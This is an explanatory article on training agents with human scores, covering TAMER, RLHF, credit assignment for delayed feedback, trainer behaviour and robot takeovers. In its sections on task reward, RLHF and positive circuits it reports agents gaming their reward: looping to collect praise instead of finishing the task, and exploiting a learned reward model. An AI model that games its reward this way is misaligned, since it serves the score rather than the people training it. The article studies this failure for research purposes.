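# Training AI agents with human scores: evaluative reinforcement learning, its methods and its limits

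## What it means to train an agent by scoring its behaviour

Evaluative reinforcement learning trains a computer agent with human scores. A person, called the trainer, watches the agent act and marks its behaviour as good or bad, and the agent learns from these marks while it continues to act. For example, a simulated robot might reach a junction where two corridors lead to the same door. The trainer presses a key for "good" when the robot takes the short corridor and another for "bad" when it takes the long one. She doesn't control the robot or explain what it did wrong. If the training works, the robot ends up taking the short corridor nearly every time.

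The terms for this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error. The state *s* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, here the robot's position and heading. The action *a* is what the agent does next. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. One run of the policy from start to finish is a rollout, τ (papers also call it a trajectory or an episode).

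In the textbook version nobody presses any keys. A program computes a reward *r* after every action, for instance 1 when the robot reaches the door and 0 otherwise. This computed number is the task reward. It needs a name of its own because the trainer's key presses are numbers too, +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", with the symbol *f* for feedback. The textbook agent aims to collect as much task reward as it can over a whole rollout, and the total is the return:

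R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a late reward worth less than an early one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot reaches the door on its third action by the short corridor and on its sixth by the long one. The short corridor has a return of 0.9² = 0.81, and the long one has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Two further quantities are forecasts of the return. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* first and follows the policy after that. The difference between them is the advantage:

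A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A robot that picks its corridor by coin toss has a value of 0.70 at the junction, so the short corridor has an advantage of +0.11 and the long one −0.11. After training, the robot takes the short corridor nine times in ten, and the value rises to 0.79. The short corridor's advantage falls to +0.02 and the long one's to −0.20, though neither corridor has changed. Advantage measures an action against the agent's current behaviour, which matters a lot when people provide the scores.

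### Scores and other kinds of feedback

A score rates the action the robot has just taken but doesn't show which action would have been better. When a robot chooses between two exits at a junction, a score of "bad" is enough to identify the other exit as the better choice. But a robot arm with seven joints can make thousands of different movements, and the same score rules out only one of them.

A demonstration carries far more information than a score, because the person steers the robot herself and the agent gets a record of states paired with the right actions. But somebody has to be able to do the task. In *TAMER*, an early paper on training by scores, Knox and Stone (2008) give the examples of piloting a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and of controlling robots with more motors than a simple control panel can handle. A person who could never fly the helicopter can still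 see that it is flying badly. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction between performing and judging in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, and describe an agent that became better at its task than the people who had scored it, which imitators seldom do. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

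Giving advice, such as "when you see a wall, turn", takes less skill than demonstrating the task, but the person has to be able to put the rule into words. Knox and Stone object that a trainer will sometimes know that the agent did badly without knowing why.

A correction gives the direction in which an action should change. In *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019), a person sends +1 or −1 about a continuous action such as a steering angle, meaning roughly "more" or "less", and the program shifts the action for that state accordingly. The method builds on COACH, a 2015 algorithm by Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar. An unrelated and better-known 2017 method, which learns from scores, is also called COACH.

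With a preference pair, the person sees two rollouts, or two pieces of one, and picks the better. Because she judges one against the other, she doesn't have to keep a consistent scale in her head, as she would when scoring rollouts one at a time. However, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a comparison conveys little information per label. It also doesn't show whether both rollouts were awful.

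Task reward is the signal most easily confused with a score, since both are numbers that follow an action. Once somebody has written the program, it supplies task reward at every step without further human effort, and the agent is supposed to accumulate as much as possible. If the robot accumulates praise in the same way, it may learn to step towards the door, step back and step forward again, earning a "good" on each approach. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which agents fell into such "positive reward cycles". A person's "good" is closer to a judgement of the action that already takes its consequences into account. Knox and Stone therefore built an agent that seeks the highest immediate score and ignores the sum of future ones, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered what will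 follow.

The trainer can score a single action, a stretch of behaviour or a whole rollout. The longer the stretch, the harder it is to decide which earlier action the score refers to, a problem called credit assignment. The trainer may also give a score without meaning to. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common division between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, which a system infers from cues such as facial expressions. Implicit feedback is harder to learn from but usually much more plentiful.

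### The person in the loop

Researchers call training an agent by scoring its behaviour "human in the loop". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) defines it as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that a trainer's positive and negative signals replace the reward function a programmer would have written. The robot acts, the trainer scores the action, and an update shifts the policy's probabilities. The robot's next action comes from the shifted policy, so each score affects the behaviour the trainer sees and scores next.

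So the trainer is always judging behaviour that the current policy produced, called on-policy data. She scores the mistakes the robot is making now, whereas a fixed set of demonstrations may not cover the unusual situations a half-trained robot gets into. She can also see whether her last "bad" had any effect, and change what she rewards as the robot improves.

People score the same action differently depending on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog was in fact following a script, and every participant eventually saw it take the same safe but roundabout route. Participants tended to praise the dog for the first step of this route if it had previously gone straight across the forbidden squares, and to scold it if it had already been taking this route or a better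 one. The advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, changes in the same way. A mediocre action has a positive advantage while the agent usually does worse, and a negative one once it usually does better. An algorithm that assumes a fixed meaning for "good" will therefore learn the wrong thing from some of its trainer's scores.

The other difficulty is stamina, because a trainer who stands in for the reward function has to supply scores regularly and consistently, and the agent has to wait for them. This is tolerable for a robot learning one simple behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) calls it "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Most of the later history of the field follows from that expense.

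### How this relates to chatbot training

Many readers will know the idea from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI credited when it released ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it responds to questions in the right format. They then have people compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model rates them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

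The same symbols apply here with some changes. The state is the user's prompt and the action is a complete answer, so in the simplest version the rollout ends after one action and needs no discounting. The reward is the number that the reward model gives the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical assumption, the difference between two answers' rewards determines the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other. An answer rated one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons.

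In the simplest version of the recipe, people finish comparing answers before reinforcement learning starts, and the reward model then scores answers in their place. It can rate millions of them. But it is extrapolating from judgements of an earlier model's output, and no human trainer is watching to notice if the new policy produces answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Developers limit this problem by penalising the new policy for straying too far from the starting model.

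The separation is a matter of degree. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people compared video clips while the agent was still learning, and the fresh comparisons kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Developers of leading chatbots now train in many rounds, so people can judge the updated policy between rounds, though never after each answer. The term "RLHF" is also used in different ways. Metz and colleagues observe that it has become nearly a synonym for learning from preferences, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues also include scores, corrections and implicit signals. Under this wider definition, training by scores is a branch of RLHF, and an older one than learning from preferences.

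*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on stored preference pairs. Its classification loss makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and the policy does not have to generate outputs during training.

### A short history

An early trial with ordinary users took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a software character that could introduce two users to each other, change the subject or keep quiet. Anyone present could reward or punish it. Over five months, 254 users did so 3,171 times, about once for every twenty actions the program took. The program learned the preferences of users who had clear ones. Its average reward still fell, partly because satisfied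 users stopped giving feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) studied how people give rewards. In MIT Media Lab's game *Sophie's Kitchen*, players taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by using a slider to send rewards between −1 and 1. The algorithm treated these rewards as feedback on what Sophie had done, but players also used them to nudge the robot towards what it should do next. When the researchers gave players a separate way to offer guidance, learning improved on several measures.

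TAMER followed in 2008, with an agent that learned to predict its trainer's scores. In 2017, the score-based COACH used the scores to adjust the policy directly. That year, researchers also turned to preference pairs. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips one to two seconds long, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. Researchers applied the approach to language models from 2019, and comparisons became the default form of human feedback after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

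Human scores came back into use in 2025 and 2026 through everyday products. A reader presses thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, or a programmer keeps a line of code that an assistant suggested, and the product's developer uses that reaction in training. The trainer is an ordinary user who came for the answer or the code.

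## Collecting the scores: what to score, when, and through what channel

The designer first has to decide how much behaviour each score covers. Suppose a robot arm chooses ten movements a second and takes twenty seconds, or 200 movements, to fetch a cup. No trainer can judge ten movements a second. She could score the run in two-second segments, which takes ten judgements, or score the whole rollout once. But credit assignment gets harder as the segments get longer. If the arm does everything right until it knocks the cup over in the last second, a single "bad" for the rollout counts against 190 good movements as well as ten clumsy ones. The agent can still learn from that score, because the good movements also appear in rollouts that end well, but it needs many rollouts to tell the good movements from the clumsy ones.

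Scoring single actions works when the agent acts slowly. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of Tetris, where an agent can place a piece about every two seconds without the game seeming unnatural. This leaves the trainer time to score each placement. The pace depends on what the designer counts as an action. The Tetris agents choose where a piece will end up, and the program handles the individual shifts and rotations.

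It can be unclear what a score refers to even when the agent acts very slowly. Cobot, the software character in LambdaMOO, acted on its own initiative only every few minutes, and the program credited any reward to the latest of these actions. But Cobot also answered people who spoke to it, and the program didn't use rewards to train these answers. Isbell and colleagues acknowledge that some users rewarded an answer and that the program credited the reward to an unrelated action.

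Whole-rollout scores suit tasks where success is obvious at the end but hard to judge earlier. Segments are a compromise between whole rollouts and single actions. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, which were long enough to contain a recognisable movement and short enough that a bad verdict applied to only a few dozen actions.

### Keys, sliders and reactions

The most common channel is a pair of keys. In the Tetris experiments in *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), each further press made the score stronger, so trainers could give any whole number from −4 to 4. The slider in *Sophie's Kitchen* allowed finer distinctions, but the robot, Sophie, kept moving while the player adjusted the slider. If two scores arrived during one action, the program used only the later one. Finer scales also help only if people use them consistently,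 and many don't.

Implicit feedback may come through a sensor, which Metz and colleagues list as a channel alongside buttons and sliders. Researchers have tried to read approval from faces and brain signals. A writing assistant can also get implicit feedback from the user's edits or from a reply such as "shorter, please".

The system has to work out whether such a reaction concerns the agent and whether it is favourable. LambdaMOO users already had commands for hugging and spanking one another, often as a joke. Isbell and colleagues counted these as reward and punishment for Cobot, but gave them smaller numerical values than the commands they had created specifically for rewarding and punishing it. A smaller value seems a sensible default for any reaction whose meaning is doubtful.

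When anyone can give scores, designers must also decide whose scores count. A few LambdaMOO users gave Cobot far more training than the rest. Isbell and colleagues expected this, so they had Cobot learn each user's preferences separately and then combine those of the people in the room. A frequent trainer could shape how Cobot behaved around her without imposing her preferences on everyone else.

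### Scores that arrive late

People need time to notice what an agent did, form an opinion and press a key. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, but in a task with fluid motion the agent is already doing something else when the score arrives. A program that credits the score to the current action will often reward or punish the wrong one.

The usual remedy is to work backwards from the key press. Suppose a score of +1 arrives 2.0 seconds into a rollout, each of the agent's steps lasts 0.5 seconds, and trainers take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. The moment the trainer was judging then lies between 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 seconds and 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 seconds. The steps from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds and from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds each cover 0.3 seconds of this window, so each gets half the credit. If the score had arrived at 2.1 seconds, the window would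 have run from 1.3 to 1.9 seconds, and the first step would have received one third of the credit and the second two thirds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the original score would have been split evenly among six steps.

In general, let *f* be the probability density of the delay. If a score arrives at time *T*, the step that ran from t₁ to t₂ gets this share of the credit:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = T − t₂ to x = T − t₁

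That is the probability that the trainer was reacting to something in that step.

Real reaction times are not uniform. Knox, Fasel and Stone proposed a gamma distribution, a curve that rises quickly to a peak and then falls off in a long tail. They matched it by eye to data from a 1984 psychology experiment by William Hockley, in which people searched a display and pressed a button to answer. Nobody can respond instantly, so they gave no credit to behavior in the last 0.3 seconds before the score. If the curve starts 0.3 seconds before the score and extends back in time, with their shape parameter of 2.0 and scale of 0.28 seconds, the score at 2.0 seconds divides as follows.

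| Step | Credit, uniform delay | Credit, gamma delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.5 s | 0% | 6% |
| 0.5–1.0 s | 0% | 21% |
| 1.0–1.5 s | 50% | 55% |
| 1.5–2.0 s | 50% | 16% |

The remaining 2% falls before the rollout began. Under the gamma curve, the step in progress when the trainer presses the key gets only about a sixth of the credit.

Knox, Fasel and Stone offered the curve as an untested conjecture. They expected the right shape to vary with the person and the difficulty of the task, and suggested adjusting it to each trainer's reaction times on a visual search task.

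Reaction time may also be the smaller part of the problem. In *GAINS*, a paper on robot training, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot arm failing at its task. Two operators watched every video five times and marked the moment at which they would have taken control. For both, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Deciding when to take control is harder than scoring a movement one has just seen, but using a 0.6-second window still assumes that the trainer has a definite moment in mind, and she may not when a failure builds up gradually.

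### How trainers behave

The delay calculation also assumes that a score refers to the past, and trainers often break this assumption. In one version of *Sophie's Kitchen*, a player could click on an object to show that a score concerned it. Players were told that scores were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do, but 15 of the 18 still rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was sitting on the shelf. As Thomaz and Breazeal point out, this can't have been praise, because Sophie had done nothing useful with either object. The players wanted her to pick it up. The program ignored the click and treated the score as ordinary reward, so a hint about the bowl could strengthen whatever Sophie had just done, such as putting down the spoon. Many players noticed that clicking on objects had no special effect and stopped doing it.

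Knox, Fasel and Stone describe a dog owner who shouts "No!" when her dog stares at a cupcake. She is punishing what she thinks the dog is about to do, not the staring itself. Such warnings are useful because an agent walking towards a cliff can learn from one before it falls. But they see no obvious way to divide the credit for a score between past and future actions. They suggest that an agent could show the trainer its planned path, so that she could score the plan as well.

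Trainers also praise more than they criticise. In *Sophie's Kitchen*, 69.8% of the scores were positive on average. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was doing little right, so her improvement doesn't explain the imbalance. Several players said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and Breazeal also suggest that players may have concluded that punishment was useless, because Sophie didn't visibly respond to it by stopping or reversing what she had done. They proposed having her undo an action after a negative score, for example by putting down the object she had just picked up.

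The evidence on how scoring changes over a session is mixed. Cobot's satisfied users in LambdaMOO stopped scoring it, and Thomaz and Breazeal expected their players in *Sophie's Kitchen* to tire in the same way. Instead, scoring rose over the first three quarters of the session and averaged 0.77 scores per action overall. Players said they gave more scores once they realised the scores were working. The circumstances probably matter too. The *Sophie's Kitchen* players were there to train the robot, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well it baked. Products that learn from their users are much more like LambdaMOO, where people had come to chat and the experiment went on for months.

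Several researchers have tried to keep trainers interested. In their 2012 Tetris study, Knox and colleagues programmed an agent to choose moves it rated as worse whenever the trainer's scores became less frequent. Trainers scored more often, but their agents did not clearly learn better. The same study compared 27 people who knew they were teaching with 30 who thought they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and their agents ended up playing about equally well.

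The following year, Li, Hung and colleagues tried a gentler approach with 51 online volunteers in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. One group trained a Tetris agent with the ordinary display. A second group also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of the agent's "uncertainty", which the program calculated from how much the current board differed from boards the trainer had already scored.

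Trainers gave more scores with either chart. Those who saw the agent's results pressed the feedback keys 165% more than those with the ordinary display, and their agents finished with an average of 1,242 lines per game against 927. Those who saw the uncertainty chart pressed the keys 390% more, but their agents averaged only 645 lines. With so few trainers, these differences in play could be due to chance, but Li and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. Any score on an unfamiliar board, right or wrong, shortened the uncertainty bar, and trainers who saw that bar scored a much wider range of boards, including many with a heap in the middle from which there was probably little to learn. Trainers seem to have worked to improve whatever the chart measured. A designer who treats a rising number of scores as progress could make the same mistake.

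### When to ask for something else

Trainers who use scores as hints may want a way to give hints. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared scores with hints. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning helped an agent with Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. At each step the students had half a second to respond. Ten could approve or disapprove of the agent's last action, and the other ten could tell it to accelerate left or right next. The students who suggested actions responded at almost twice the rate, and their responses agreed with the best strategy almost twice as often.

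A suggestion can also carry more information. Picking one action out of eight conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while "good" or "bad" conveys at most one.

However, the experiment favoured suggestions. Bignold and colleagues explained the winning strategy to everyone first, so the students always had a correct action to suggest. The best direction in Mountain Car also stays the same for many steps, so a suggestion that came a step late was usually still right. A late score was more likely to be applied to an action the student hadn't meant to score, since the agent could change direction at any step. With only ten people in each group, the exact size of the gap means little. The result still supports asking for the next action when the trainer knows it and can name it in time. Scores remain useful when she can't, as with the simulated helicopter.

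### Takeovers

On real robots, where a mistake can break something, researchers now often let a person take control. The operator watches the arm with a controller in hand, steers it back when it starts to go wrong, and then hands back control. The takeover works like a score of "bad" for what the arm was doing, and it also records what the operator did instead. A separate signal, usually from an image classifier trained to recognise the finished task, marks whether the rollout succeeded.

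Takeovers have the same timing problem as scores. In GAINS, the method that Zhang and colleagues built after their video experiment, the agent receives +10 for success and −1 for the step just before a takeover. An operator who sometimes reacts quickly and sometimes slowly will therefore penalise different steps for the same mistake. Suppose one movement leads to a return of 10 half the time and −1 the other half, depending on when the operator steps in, and another reliably leads to 4.5. An ordinary agent learns only the average return, which is 4.5 for both movements. GAINS estimates the whole spread of possible returns. To act, it draws several candidate movements from its policy and picks the one with the highest average over the lower part of its spread, which here is the reliable one.

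GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes of training on two real robot arms, one picking up a spoon and the other plugging in a USB connector. In simulation, it arranged boxes successfully in 94% of trials, well ahead of RLIF, an earlier method that treats every takeover as an exact label. Success fell when the researchers replaced the spread with a single average.

The evidence that GAINS handles inconsistency specifically is weaker. Zhang and colleagues never varied how consistent the operators were, so the advantage of GAINS may come from more cautious learning in general. In the simulated tasks, people decided only when to step in, and a trained program then steered. For the two hardest tasks, where GAINS had a clear lead, the researchers had trained that program with GAINS. On the two easier tasks, a competing method that relies on imitating the corrections did about as well.

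Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, deal with the other kind of imprecision, in what the operator does once she has control. They treat each takeover as a preference pair. At the moment she steps in, the robot has proposed one action, a_r, and she carries out another, a_h. An extra term in training pulls the policy's action *a* towards hers and away from the one she rejected, by reducing

β(s) × ( ‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_r‖ )

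where the bars denote distance. The weight β(s) depends on the situation. Where a takeover occurred, its target is σ(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a)), in which σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *Q* is the agent's own estimate of how well each action will turn out. If the human action looks better by 2 points, the target is 0.88. Once the robot's own action looks better by 2 points, the target drops to 0.12, and her old correction has little further influence. In situations where nobody stepped in, training pushes the weight towards zero.

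Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a sandbag. Working alone afterwards, the arm succeeded in 100%, 70% and 68% of trials, respectively. SILRI, a method that imitates the operator's corrections more directly, reached 100%, 46% and 66%. When Mo and colleagues' arm learned from the takeovers alone, without the success signal, its success rate on the bell task fell to 34%.

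In the main sandbag experiment, the operator moved the arm back near the right path. In a second version, her corrections were cruder: she only moved the arm away from danger, which often made no progress towards the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A method that imitates the operator copies the retreat as if it were part of the task, whereas OHP-RL can give it less weight once the robot has found something better.

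Takeovers still require more of a person than scores do. The operator needs a controller and some skill in using it, and both 2026 systems also started their real-robot training with a small set of successful demonstrations. But if a rough rescue is nearly as useful as a good correction, she doesn't have to be an expert at the task, as long as she can tell when the robot is about to fail and knows how to back it away.

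## Learning a model of the trainer's scores: TAMER and Deep TAMER

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, uses a trainer's scores to fit a model that predicts the score she would give to any action in any situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score. Knox and Stone first tried the method on Tetris in 2008. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) extended it to tasks that move too fast for anyone to score each action separately.

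The method assumes that the trainer has a function H(s, a) in her head, which gives the score she thinks action *a* deserves in state *s*. The program only ever gets occasional samples of this function, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ(s, a). The agent then repeats the following loop:

1. Observe the state *s*.
2. Compute Ĥ(s, a) for every available action, and take the action with the highest value.
3. Check whether the trainer has given a score *h* since the last step.
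4. If she has, divide the credit for it among the recent steps.
5. Adjust Ĥ so that its prediction for those steps moves towards *h*.

If the trainer gives no score, the program skips the last two steps. It doesn't treat silence as a score of zero, because the trainer may be distracted, or may have been happy with the result and left. The agent can keep acting on its predictions after she leaves.

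### One update, worked through

Knox and Stone used a linear model. The program describes each step by a short list of numbers, called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

When a score *h* arrives, the program compares it with the model's predictions for the recent steps, averaged according to each step's share of the credit, cₜ. The loss is half the squared difference:

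L = ½ (h − Σ cₜ Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ))²

Moving the weights a small distance downhill on this loss gives the update, in which α is the step size:

w ← w + α × (h − Σ cₜ Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ)) × Σ cₜ fₜ

Take a Tetris agent with only two features: the number of holes a placement adds to the board, and the number of rows it adds to the tallest column. The current weights are −0.16 for holes and −0.18 for height. The agent drops a piece that adds two holes and one row, so the model predicts a score of 2 × (−0.16) + 1 × (−0.18) = −0.5. The trainer gives −1. Tetris is slow enough for the whole score to go to this one placement, so the error is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become

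- holes: −0.16 + 0.1 × (−0.5) × 2 = −0.26
- height: −0.18 + 0.1 × (−0.5) × 1 = −0.23

The model would now predict −0.75 for the same placement, halfway between its old prediction and the trainer's score. The update also changes what the agent does on boards the trainer has never scored. Suppose the next piece must add either a hole or a row. The agent would have chosen the hole under the old weights, which give −0.16 for the hole and −0.18 for the row. It now chooses the row, because the new weights give −0.26 for the hole and −0.23 for the row.

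If the score had been split equally between that placement and another that added one row and no holes, the program would first have averaged their features, giving one hole and one row. The prediction would have been −0.34 and the error −0.66, so both weights would have fallen by 0.066. Holes would have accounted for a smaller share of the correction, because only one of the two placements made any.

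The agent only compares actions with each other, so it behaves correctly once the model ranks them as the trainer would, even if the predictions don't match her scores exactly. This is partly why TAMER can learn from so few scores.

The trainer also takes over exploration. Most reinforcement learning agents have to try some actions at random to find out whether they are good. A TAMER agent can always take its top-rated action, because each negative score lowers the predicted score for that action until another action's is higher. This fails if the trainer hasn't thought of the best action. She will praise a decent action, and the agent will keep taking it instead of trying the better one.

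### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained agents in the 2008 Tetris experiment, five who knew artificial intelligence well and four with no background in computer science. None of them knew how the agent learned or which features it used. They practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. The model had 22 features, including the height of each column, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. The trainer judged each placement while the agent was already making the next, so scores took effect one piece late and an agent could repeat a mistake once before the punishment took effect.

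By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone also ran Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates action values from task reward, and it cleared about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. They took the other results in this table from earlier publications.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
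|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

A different version of relational reinforcement learning reached about 42 lines by its third game, which makes TAMER's lead look smaller. But that agent had lost most of its skill by its fifth game and never recovered.

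The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy search, which try out many sets of weights and keep those that play well, ended up performing thousands of times better than TAMER. They needed thousands of games, which are easy to run in a simulator but risky on a robot that can break. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped scoring by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could improve further.

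Some of the far stronger programs used the same kind of linear model, so Knox and Stone suspected that the problem was how TAMER learned. It adjusted the weights by a fixed step after each score, a method that had worked badly for Sarsa-style agents in Tetris too. Knox and Stone also suggested that 22 features might be enough to describe a very good way of playing but not enough to predict a person's scores. They tested neither explanation. The ceiling was probably at least partly specific to this first version, because the TAMER agents in Li and colleagues' later study cleared hundreds of lines per game. The trainer also mattered a lot. In another study, eight of the 27 people who trained Tetris agents ended up with agents that couldn't clear ten lines.

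In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so the program had to spread each score over several steps. In the 2009 experiment, 19 people each trained three agents for twenty attempts at the hill, and Knox and Stone counted only the second and third agents. They compared these with two Sarsa agents, one tuned to do well within three attempts and the other within twenty. They had chosen the Sarsa settings through fifty or more rounds of trial and error.

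On average, the human-trained agents reached the top faster throughout than the Sarsa agent tuned for three attempts. They beat the Sarsa agent tuned for twenty only for the first five attempts, after which it caught up. Agents with the five best trainers beat both Sarsa agents throughout, and those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the agent tuned for twenty. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. TAMER's advantage in both tasks was a quick start, so it made sense that Knox and Stone proposed using human scores early on and task reward for fine-tuning, an idea they later developed as TAMER+RL.

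### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent considers only the score for its next action. Researchers call such an agent myopic.

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer's score for an action already accounts for its later consequences. When she rewards the robot for turning into the short corridor, her score includes the benefit of reaching the door sooner. If the robot then added the scores it expected for the next several steps, it would count that benefit again.

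This assumption makes learning much easier. A task reward that arrives at the end of a game may be due to any of hundreds of earlier moves, and working out which ones led to it is the hard part of reinforcement learning. A trainer's score concerns behaviour from the last few seconds, so the program can treat the score as a label on that behaviour and use supervised learning, as programs do when they learn to recognise objects in photographs from labelled examples.

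Myopic learning also puts more work on the trainer, who has to judge every kind of step. The agent learns what to do at each point without learning the goal of the task. If someone blocks the short corridor, its model doesn't represent the door as a goal to reach by another route.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone pointed out that every earlier system trained on human scores had discounted the future unusually heavily, a pattern that apparently no one had noticed. Cobot used a discount factor (γ) of 0.7 and *Sophie's Kitchen* used 0.75, whereas reinforcement learning from a programmed reward rarely uses a value below 0.9. A study of a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a score one second ahead kept 13% of its value. Knox and Stone had to email some of the researchers to find out which discount factors they had used.

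### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone thought this happened because trainers tend to praise more than they criticise, so a far-sighted agent can earn the highest total score by never finishing the task.

Suppose a robot can walk a four-step loop that brings it back to where it started, and its model predicts scores of +1, +1, +1 and −1 for the four steps. Each lap nets +2. From the same starting point, a five-step route leads to the door, where the task ends, and every step on that route earns +1. The total value of each choice depends on the discount factor:

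| γ | Circle for ever | Walk to the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.94 |
| 0.8 | 3.27 | 3.36 |
| 0.9 | 5.76 | 4.10 |
| 0.99 | 50.75 | 4.90 |
| 1 | no limit | 5.00 |

With γ at 0.8 the robot still heads for the door, but at 0.9 it goes round in circles. Extra praise at the door is little help, because with γ at 0.99 the final step would need a score of about 49 to make finishing worthwhile, and with γ at 1 no score would be large enough. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. A myopic robot leaves the loop at the fourth step, where it expects −1 and takes any other action with a higher predicted score. It can still go round in circles if every step of a loop is the top-rated action at that point, but the trainer can stop this by punishing one of the steps until another action has a higher predicted score.

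Positive circuits require trainers who praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone added up the scores of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car, and found that 45 had given more praise than punishment, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines had mostly praised them.

To see how this praise affects a far-sighted agent, Knox and Stone froze the score models from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and trained new agents with the models' predictions as their reward, using discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts at the hill, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, with the car still in the valley when time ran out. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents also collected more predicted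 praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, as one would expect if they were circling to earn it. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models, and each repeated a loop.

But those trainers had been working with myopic agents and had probably adapted their scoring to them. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which each person trained an agent that used the discount factor being tested. Online workers guided a simulated robot through a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Training stopped after the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. The researchers kept data from 42 trainers, spread over five discount factors.

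Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. Significantly more robots reached the goal all five times with γ at 0 than with γ at 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal were those whose trainers gave the highest proportion of praise. Of the 42 score models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

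Some trainers noticed the problem and changed their approach. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most of them punished more than they praised. One trainer, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Making every score negative would give the robot an incentive to finish, even by falling into a pit if that were quicker, and the trainer could no longer teach it which endings are good.

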